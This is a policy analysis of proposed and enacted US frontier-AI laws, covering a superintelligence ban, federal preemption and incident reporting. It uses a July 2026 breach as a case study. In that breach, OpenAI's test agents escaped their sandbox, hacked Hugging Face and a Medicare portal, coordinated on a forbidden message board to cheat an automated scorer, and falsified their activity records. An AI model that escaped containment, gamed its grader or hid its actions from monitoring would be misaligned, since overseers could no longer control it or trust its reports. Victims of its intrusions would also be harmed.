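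The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track the extent to which AI is building AI, according to Whitesides's office. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Tracking would not slow AI development, but it would give a later ban a factual basis.

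### The case for prohibition

Supporters of a ban cite developers' own statements. Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let company leaders make their technology more powerful when they admit they don't fully understand it and are losing control of it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the companies openly say success could well end human life, and he compared this to Russian roulette. Some of their employees agree, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Speaking for himself, he endorsed the bill and called an "existential catastrophe" the most likely result of the current path.

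If the developers are right about the danger, requiring them to disclose it does not reduce it. Under SB 53, a company could publish a framework admitting that it might lose control of its next model, then release the model without breaking any rule. A kill switch would help only if the system could not evade it, and a superintelligence might be able to.

Supporters also do not trust companies to stop voluntarily. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to honor them. Competition helps explain why they have not. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both expressed support for slowing down if others did too, according to the Office of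 Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A law that bound every American developer would remove part of that competitive pressure.

The weakest step in this argument is the move from present failures to a permanent ban. Companies' failure to contain today's models is good evidence that they are not ready to build something much more capable, but it doesn't show that nobody ever will be. According to a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have called for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. A conditional ban like this fits the evidence better than a permanent one, though Congress could repeal a permanent ban if the evidence changed.

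### Definition, detection and work abroad

The vague definition is more troubling in a criminal law than in a disclosure law because due process requires a criminal statute to give fair notice of what it prohibits. A developer often can't tell what a model will be able to do until after training, so an engineer might finish a training run believing it was lawful and then learn from test results that it was not.

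Supporters can reply that the department would review plans before development, so the ban would be a backstop against companies that ignored the review. The pause also depends on a number that a company can calculate in advance. That reply is persuasive if the department's rules specify which tests count and which humans the models are compared with, and if a company that follows an approved plan is safe from prosecution. The department could revise the list of tests as models changed, to keep it from going out of date.

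Enforcement also depends on finding secret training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on the scale of training, verified by tracking AI chips, and restrictions on dangerous research. Advanced chips are a good target for tracking because they are expensive and come from few manufacturers. But at the rated speed of the A100 chip, 10^25 operations would take only about 1,000 chips running for a year, far fewer than the largest data centers hold. Research is even harder to monitor because new ideas can be shared by email. Chip tracking would therefore work best against very large projects, and the limit on training would probably have to fall as training became more efficient.

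Developers could also respond by training their next models in another country, beyond the reach of American inspectors. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill's charter requirement would make moving less attractive, since a company would still need federal permission to sell advanced AI in the United States. The bill would also make it national policy to seek agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls, which could deny chips to countries that hosted superintelligence projects.

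Sanders compares this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear arms control with Mikhail Gorbachev, and argues that rivals can make a deal when both fear the same weapon. The comparison suggests that rivals could want an AI agreement, but it would be harder to enforce than an arms treaty. Inspectors could count missiles and watch a government destroy them, whereas someone can copy a model's weights onto a few disks. Inspectors would therefore have to find a dangerous model before anyone finished training it.

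## Attempts to override state laws

While some members of Congress wrote new rules for frontier developers, others tried to remove rules that states had already made. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can preempt, or override, a state's AI law by passing a statute. The statute can set a "ceiling," which stops states from going beyond the federal rules, or a "floor," which lets them go further. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, and many states require more.

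### From the moratorium to the White House framework

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill. It spared laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced the other state AI laws with "essentially nothing". On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

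Supporters tried again that autumn. In November, Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but dropped the idea in early December after members of both parties objected.

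Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order requires the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also bars states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some of the money in a $42 billion federal program to extend high-speed internet, specifically the money left after a state has paid to build its networks.

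In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework was only a request, so it did not change any state law.

### What an executive order can do to a state law

A president can direct federal officials but cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this argument in an op-ed four days after Trump signed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force can sue a state over its AI law, but a judge will strike down the law only if it violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute.

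One of the order's theories is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that harder to argue in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). It rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A state AI law that favored local companies over out-of-state ones would be more vulnerable, but SB 53 applies to developers wherever they are based.

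The administration's authority to withhold broadband money is also uncertain, because Congress decides what conditions come with federal grants. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, since Congress had not approved that condition. A state that lost broadband money could make the same argument. The administration would reply that Congress gave the Commerce Department discretion over how states spend the remaining money.

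The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement in July 2026. It describes a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement is an agency's interpretation of the law, and a court can disagree with it.

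No court appears to have ruled on these theories by 4 December 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act on discrimination by AI systems. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder law before any judge had decided the case. Businesses had complained about the act from the start, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason. But a state that wants to avoid years of litigation may weaken a law it could have defended successfully.

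### The three-year freeze in the June draft

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have set federal rules and, for three years, overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

Bullock explains why this provision would probably have preempted many more state laws than SB 53 and its equivalents. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have had to interpret it. The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which would cover almost any law that mentions AI. But it is broader than "expressly regulates", the wording of the federal law on junk email, which covers only laws that name the preempted subject.

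Courts faced with similar wording have looked at a law's practical effect. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), federal law barred states from adding to the federal rules for slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk, and the Supreme Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state rule on what chatbots may say to children could count as a rule on development if a company could obey it only by retraining its model.

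Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law that forbids developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have overridden several states' child safety laws for chatbots. In a letter on 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

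Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowed the preemption clause before introducing the FRONTIER Act, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, set rules for their own use of AI, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. Unlike the June freeze, section 9(b) has no expiration date.

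The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The word "new" makes it less certain that the clause would override them. If it means obligations created after the bill becomes law, all three laws would remain in force. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, a state could keep a rule that merely copied the federal text. A court would probably try to follow the sponsors' intention, but Congress could remove the ambiguity by deleting the word.

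Bullock wrote of the June draft that trading state rules on catastrophic risk for equivalent federal ones would be "a very reasonable compromise". Section 9(b) comes much closer to that trade, but states would still lose authority in places where the federal bill puts nothing in its place:

- **Smaller models.** The federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while section 9(b) protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A state could not require the maker of a small model for designing viruses to disclose its safety tests, though no federal rule would require it either.
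- **The first year.** Section 9(b) has no delayed start. Federal duties to write a framework and hire an auditor begin a year after enactment, so for most of that year no American law might require a framework.
- **Ordinary incidents.** The clause on reporting covers any "material failure of a safety mitigation", with no mention of catastrophe. A state might be unable to make chatbot developers report that their suicide safeguards had failed for adult users.

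Section 9(b) does not mention bans on release. A state could arguably revive SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even though it could not require the developer to publish a safety plan. Developers would argue that such a ban interfered with the federal system as a whole, and they might win. A clause meant to spare companies from state regulation should settle whether states can ban releases, since that is the most severe kind of regulation.

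The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* warns of a different danger, that the bill would displace existing state laws while courts might strike down its own rules. If judges struck down the federal disclosure rules but upheld section 9(b), states could not fill the gap. Congress could prevent this by making section 9(b) apply only to subjects on which the federal rules are in force. That would also solve the problem of the first year.

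### Trahan's federal floor

The revised bill that Trahan outlined on 19 November 2026 would replace this maximum standard with a minimum one, so it would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him.

Judges may find it hard to decide which of two laws is more protective. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours, but only when someone has died. The July version of the federal bill allows 72 hours but covers many more incidents. If judges compared the laws rule by rule, a developer would report deaths to the state within 24 hours and other covered incidents to Commerce within 72. If they compared the laws as a whole, the state might lose its faster deadline for fatal incidents. The final text should specify a rule-by-rule comparison because it keeps the stronger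 protection in each case.

Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Butler would rely more on the ordinary principle that federal law overrides a state law that directly conflicts with it. This would avoid the comparison, because a developer that can obey both laws must do so.

### Utah's HB 286

In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and former Google sales manager, proposed a law much like SB 53. His bill, HB 286, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. It passed a House committee without opposition.

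On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia, who says he withdrew it, plans to bring it back in the coming session as a state senator. He beat a sitting Republican senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

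| What HB 286 would require | Under section 9(b) | Under a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Overridden | Survives where it is stricter than the federal duty |
| Incident reports to a Utah office within 15 days | Overridden | Federal 72-hour deadline applies; a separate report to Utah might survive |
| Child protection plan for chatbots with a million monthly users | Survives under the exception for minors | Survives |
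| Right of whistleblowers to sue | Probably survives, because section 9 does not mention whistleblowers | Survives |

Utah would lose the parts of HB 286 that deal with catastrophic risk if federal law set a ceiling on state rules. It would keep them if federal law set only a floor, but they would add little to most large developers' obligations, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for federal safety plans and HB 286 resembles the lighter California law.

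The difference matters more for a company that the federal duty doesn't cover. Suppose a developer earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI over three years. It falls below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold, so it would not have to write a federal safety plan. Utah could still require a plan if the federal law were only a floor, but section 9(b) would prevent any state from doing so.

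Neither version would have stopped the White House from sending its letter. A floor would protect Utah's legal right to pass the bill, but legislators could still decide that fighting a president of their own party was not worth it.

### The case for one national rule

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued at the December panel covered by Keith that differing state rules can put companies in an impossible position. He gave the example of online safety, where some laws require websites to verify users' ages while others restrict collecting or keeping the information needed to do so. He also warned that states might define AI products differently and that compliance costs would hurt small businesses most.

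Another objection to state rules is democratic. A frontier developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a state that controls that training makes policy for people who can't vote there. This is a strong argument against letting one state ban a model, but a much weaker one against a disclosure law, since a safety plan published for California does readers in Texas no harm and may help them.

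National security is the best reason for Congress to act. Bullock argues that only the federal government has the expertise and resources to manage the most serious risks, and that it needs years to build the necessary staff. Federal testers can use classified intelligence that a state agency would not have. Sending reports about stolen model weights to several state offices also gives spies more places to find those reports.

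Congress could create a federal testing office without overriding any state laws. The office and preemption are linked mostly for political reasons. Obernolte wanted preemption and Trahan wanted federal oversight, and each accepted the other's demand to get a bill. Jung, of the policy group TechFreedom, also concludes that preemption will need a bipartisan compromise.

### The case for state authority

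Preempting state rules on catastrophic risk without a working federal replacement would leave the public with less protection than it has now, because Congress has no such rules in place. States can also correct their mistakes sooner. New York replaced the main article of the RAISE Act about three months after Governor Hochul signed it. If a federal law that barred stricter state rules contained a similar mistake, every state would have to wait for Congress to fix it.

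Fiefia told the panel that the three-year freeze in the June draft was too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but let states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Although he opposes broad preemption, this division resembles section 9's exceptions.

Bullock worries most that a federal override would block laws that states have not yet written. SB 53 and its equivalents were first steps, and legislators may want stronger laws in 2027 or 2028 if models become more dangerous. Such laws have been much harder to pass in Congress than in state legislatures, so a federal ceiling set in 2026 might stay in place long after it was out of date.

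States can also make mistakes quickly, as Colorado did with an act that it had to replace after two years. But that act mostly affected companies that did business in Colorado, while a bad federal law would apply nationwide.

### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue from the economic growth Wagener expects if businesses adopt AI faster.

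That forecast is ambitious. Federal taxes are roughly 17% of national income, so raising another $561 billion would require about $3.3 trillion of extra income, a little under 1% of the country's likely output over the decade. Removing state laws would have that effect only if they were holding back AI adoption a great deal. Wagener's figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and CCIA represents companies that would benefit from preemption.

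The $600 billion estimate covers state AI regulation in general, including rules on hiring, health insurance and political advertising. Those rules might make a hospital or a bank hesitate to use AI. A frontier law that requires Anthropic to publish a safety plan is unlikely to have that effect, unless compliance costs noticeably raise Anthropic's prices. Section 9(b) would remove only frontier laws, so even if the estimate is right, the section's supporters can't claim the $600 billion for it.

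The estimate also measures the benefit of removing regulation without subtracting the harm the regulation would have prevented. Some of that harm, such as a cyberattack that closed factories, would also reduce tax revenue.

### How far do the frontier laws conflict?

The main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws do not appear to conflict in the strict sense, where a company can't obey one law without breaking another.

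| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | How to satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Publish one document covering all the required subjects |
| Incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours | Use the shortest deadline that applies |
| Disclosure statement and fee | No | Yes | Yes | File in New York and Illinois |
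| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | Hire an auditor |

Bullock calls the three laws' transparency provisions "substantially identical". The similarity is partly deliberate, since New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California. Fiefia, who co-chairs a national group of state lawmakers on AI policy, has said they are "coming together" because of concern about a patchwork of state laws.

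Companies have to duplicate some work, and they can face several penalties for one mistake. A developer that violated its framework for the first time could owe up to $1 million in each of the three states.

The burden would grow if more states passed similar laws. Suppose each state's paperwork cost a developer $200,000 a year. Three states would cost it $600,000, or 0.12% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Fifty would cost $10 million, or 2%, without making anyone safer if every state required the same paperwork. The laws could also diverge, because New York's regulator can add reporting requirements and each state's Attorney General can interpret the same framework differently.

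The patchwork argument is therefore mostly a prediction about future frontier laws, although Schruers's example suggests that it already has some merit in other areas of technology law. Illinois's audit rule is open to a different complaint, that the strictest state ends up setting the standard for everyone. Whether that is bad depends on whether the audits are worthwhile.

CCIA could fairly object that a federal floor leaves companies with much the same paperwork, because it would not reduce the number of state rules. To reduce this burden, Congress could require states to accept a copy of a federal report wherever the two laws ask for the same information. Developers would file most reports once, and states could still ask for anything the federal report left out. SB 53 already allows something similar, since California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers meet the law's incident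 reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least as strict.

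## One incident under each bill: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. AI agents built on the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no one had told them to attack another company. Small differences in wording determine which laws and bills would have applied.

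### What happened

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the sequence of events. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from hacking so that it could measure their full ability, and it had tried to isolate the test from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

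Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day. One of the models behind the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The other, which did most of the hacking, was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an outside review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on the test.

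OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden access to the internet. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service the agents used, and they took the service offline. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

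### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define "critical safety incident" identically. The two main House bills use different definitions.

| Event | The three state laws | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Counts only if it causes death or injury | Counts | Not listed |
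| Loss of control | Counts only if it causes death or injury | Counts | Counts if the model pursues an unintended goal |
| Deception by the model | Counts if it is meant to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring and shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Same as the state laws | Counts if the model hides something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism |
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as the state laws | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |

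The breach caused no known deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause could have made it reportable under SB 53. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The outside review later found that they had. Agents looked for ways to falsify their own activity records, and about 7% of the records the reviewers evaluated contained small falsifications.

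OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, which is not obviously part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". But the agents believed the scorer would check their records for signs of cheating, which is a kind of monitoring.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads SB 53 as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading is too broad. The deception clause excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, and OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking.

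Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the actual harm was so limited. But the clause concerns risk, and an unsupervised cyberattack that could foreseeably do over $1 billion in damage is a catastrophic risk under SB 53. In its report, OpenAI calls the hacking abilities its agents showed "a critical shift in the security landscape". A court could reasonably decide the breach was reportable.

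Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The review that described the falsified records came out 16 days later. If the clause did apply, OpenAI had to report within 15 days of discovery, or by 4 August counting from 20 July. New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines would have fallen on 23 July if those duties had been in force.

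The FRONTIER Act would avoid the argument about deception because it counts any loss of control. OpenAI would have had to report to the Commerce Department by 23 July. It could easily have met that deadline, since it told the public on 21 July.

But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a broad reading would make the deadline earlier. If the term covers agents taking over an internal service, OpenAI arguably knew enough on 5 July and had to report by 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. A report on 21 July would have been 13 days late, with a possible fine of $13 million. If the term covers a single agent's forbidden internet access, the deadline could have fallen in May.

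A cautious developer might therefore report every minor misbehavior, and a bolder one almost nothing. Congress could clarify the duty by specifying, for example, that a developer has lost control when an agent enters a system the developer tried to keep it out of. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking only for a brief notice at first when a full report would interfere with the response to the incident. That would make a broad definition less burdensome.

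The AI Kill Switch Act would also set a 15-day deadline, which would have fallen on 4 August, but OpenAI could have objected on two grounds. First, the bill applies to incidents outside structured testing, and the agents were taking a structured test, although Hugging Face was not part of it. Second, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, which would include GPT-5.6 Sol but probably not the research model.

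State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believes SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach. OpenAI could have disputed whether the agents' behavior raised the risk of critical harm, but the state would not have had to show deception.

### Would the breach have led to an audit?

None of the three state laws requires an audit after an incident, and a breach would not bring forward Illinois's yearly one.

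Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could order an extra assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), or the IVO might itself conclude that an earlier favorable finding no longer held because of the breach. If the IVO reached that conclusion on 21 July, it would have to send Commerce and OpenAI a new report by 28 July. OpenAI would have to send Commerce its response, along with the IVO's opinion of that response, by 18 August. All this assumes that Commerce had already licensed an IVO and that OpenAI had hired it.

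The actual review was voluntary, and OpenAI set its scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only a short period in July. The reviewers put the official start at 26 June, though nearly all the records they read were from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the May warnings, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. An IVO would have to assess the company's governance and risk monitoring, so it could ask why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

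In the voluntary review, OpenAI gave the reviewers more than a thousand unredacted records, and they took no payment apart from free use of its models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

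### Could the government have stopped the models?

None of the three state laws lets an official suspend a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order issued on 21 July could have covered even the internal research model and lasted until 4 September.

OpenAI stopped training and running the research model on 25 July without an order. An order on 21 July would have stopped it only a few days sooner, though it would also have prevented the company from restarting the model too soon. An order on 6 July could have prevented the breach. But to issue it, the Secretary would have had to know about the compromised internal service and conclude that it pointed to a risk of mass death or $1 billion in damage. At that time, OpenAI's own leaders did not yet appreciate what the agents were doing.

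The Kill Switch Act's emergency power would face the same objections about structured testing and the unreleased research model. Senator Mark Warner's bill on testing before release would not have applied to a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The Risk Evaluation Act is more likely to cover such a model because its duties begin with training, but it would not let the Energy Department stop a test.

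A more recent proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, responds directly to the breach. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced it on 9 September. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring their actions. These guidelines might have helped OpenAI notice the message board sooner, but they would not give officials a way to shut it down.

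### Could Hugging Face sue?

The state frontier laws and the FRONTIER Act give Hugging Face no right to sue OpenAI. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would generally help only if OpenAI's conduct counted as intentional or knowing. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety, told KQED that the same intrusion would probably be criminal if a foreign state had carried it out on purpose.

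OpenAI says its models' actions were unintended, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent". Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Limits on suits over purely financial losses might hinder a negligence claim.

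The proposed liability bills would lead to different results:

- **AI LEAD Act.** Hugging Face might be unable to sue because it is a company rather than an individual.
- **AI Agent Accountability Act.** OpenAI knew its agents could hack, so the case would depend on whether it had reasonable safeguards. Hugging Face would point to the warnings in June and July. OpenAI would reply that it had fixed the flaws it knew about and that the agents then found another.
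- **CLAIM Act.** Hugging Face would have to show that the agents caused its losses, but OpenAI could not defend itself by proving that it had been careful.

State attorneys general have acted without waiting for new laws. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later. Neither state has a frontier AI law, so both must be relying on other powers. California's attorney general has also opened an investigation.

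### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI told Australia about the access on 10 September. Even if it learned of the access as late as 31 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 3 September. A 15-day deadline would have expired before 10 September unless OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August. SB 53's deadline would have applied only if someone had been hurt or the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. The FRONTIER Act's deadline would have applied if the access counted as a loss of control.

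These deadlines are for reports to American officials, so OpenAI could have met them without telling Australia anything. The FRONTIER Act counts deaths and damage abroad, since its definition of catastrophic risk has no geographic limit. But a developer has to contact police only if someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger, and contacting an American agency with jurisdiction would apparently be enough.

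Commerce might also hesitate to forward a report, because under the bill only staff with a specific need to know may have access to it. Congress could require developers to notify the victim of a breach directly, even if the victim is in another country. Under such a rule, the Australian government could have started protecting the portal without waiting for the U.S. government.

### If 60 people had died

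Suppose the agents had broken into a hospital network on 12 July, 60 patients had died as a result, and OpenAI had still discovered its role on 20 July. The breach would clearly be reportable in all three states. OpenAI would have to report it to California by 4 August, 23 days after the deaths. If patients were still in danger, OpenAI would have to alert an authority such as the police by 21 July. It would have to report the breach to New York and Illinois by 23 July.

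A single death would have made this loss of control reportable. The threshold of 50 people matters more when a person directs the model. If a criminal used a model to poison 40 people, the developer would probably not have to report it under the state laws or the FRONTIER Act, because the developer had not lost control of the model and the harm was below the threshold.

The deaths in the hospital attack would not change the FRONTIER Act's 23 July deadline or its audit powers, but they would make an emergency order easier to justify. Under the Kill Switch Act, the deaths would meet a second condition for an order, but the attack would still have started in a structured test.

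The patients' families could sue for negligence under existing state law, and the AI LEAD Act would help them because they are individuals. SB 53 would impose a fine only for failing to report the deaths, not for the deaths themselves.

### The main laws and bills compared

| Law or bill | Covered firms | Trigger | Duty | Deadline | Penalty | Enforcer | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
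| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties above $500 million in revenue | Release or critical safety incident | Publish framework and release reports; report incidents | 15 days for incidents; 24 hours if life is at risk | Up to $1 million per violation | State Attorney General | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus disclosure statements | 72 hours for incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
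| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus yearly audit | 72 hours for incidents; audits from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | State Attorney General | Enacted; main duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Release, incident or imminent catastrophic risk | Report; larger firms also need audits; obey emergency orders | 72 hours for incidents; 24 hours if life is at risk | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day and prison for defying an order | Commerce Department and attorneys general | In House committees |
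| AI Kill Switch Act | Operators with $500 million in revenue from a costly AI system | Sabotage of a shutdown, concealment, an unintended goal or serious harm | Keep a shutdown ability; report incidents; obey orders | 15 days for incidents | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Secretary of Homeland Security issues orders | In House committee |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations | Start of training | Join government testing | Before release | At least $1 million a day | Energy Department runs the program | In Senate committee |
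| Warner's testing bill | Developers of models with dangerous capabilities | Planned release | Give the NSA access | 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day | Federal government | Introduced |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers and some business users of AI | Harm from carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Pay damages | None for reporting | Damages; civil penalties in federal suits | Individuals and attorneys general | Introduced |
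| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking by an agent | Use reasonable safeguards | None for reporting | Damages and criminal penalties | Victims, attorneys general and prosecutors | Announced |
| CLAIM Act | Developers of agents | Harm to a third party | Pay damages even if careful | None for reporting | Damages | Injured third parties | Draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Anyone building covered AI | Superintelligence, or training above 10^25 operations during the pause | Stop; later, get federal approval | Immediate | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Federal prosecutors and a new department | Introduced |

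## The argument from competition with China

Opponents of these bills often say that American rules would help China. On 13 September 2026, reporters asked President Trump whether AI needed stricter regulation or a slower pace. He replied that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026).

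In Townhall's *Ted Cruz* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz predicts that the winner of the AI race will gain trillions of dollars of investment and millions of jobs. He considers it more important that "whatever country wins, their values will suffuse AI", and lists China's as surveillance, espionage, propaganda and social control. *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI*, published by the free-market magazine Reason, argues that differing state laws hurt national security because start-ups can't afford the lawyers they need to comply.

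The argument depends on four claims:

1. Safety rules slow American developers.
2. Chinese developers would not slow down too.
3. The American lead is short enough to lose.
4. Losing it would be worse than the risk the rules reduce.

### What compliance costs

There appears to be no public estimate of the cost of complying with the FRONTIER Act. The $600 billion estimate from the trade group CCIA covers state AI rules of every kind, and Reason's article gives no figure. Financial audits offer a rough guide. The largest American companies pay their auditors tens of millions of dollars a year.

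Suppose a developer's audits and reports cost $20 million a year. A company that just meets the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold has spent about $333 million a year on AI, so compliance would take 6% of its AI budget. For a company at the $10 billion threshold, it would take 0.6%.

An estimate cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* helps convert that money into time. IFP, a think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, it adds a little over three months. A company that bought 6% less computing power would then be about nine days behind where it would otherwise have been, and one that bought 0.6% less would be less than a day behind.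 The calculation leaves out the time engineers would spend with auditors, but it suggests that the expense itself would barely affect the lead.

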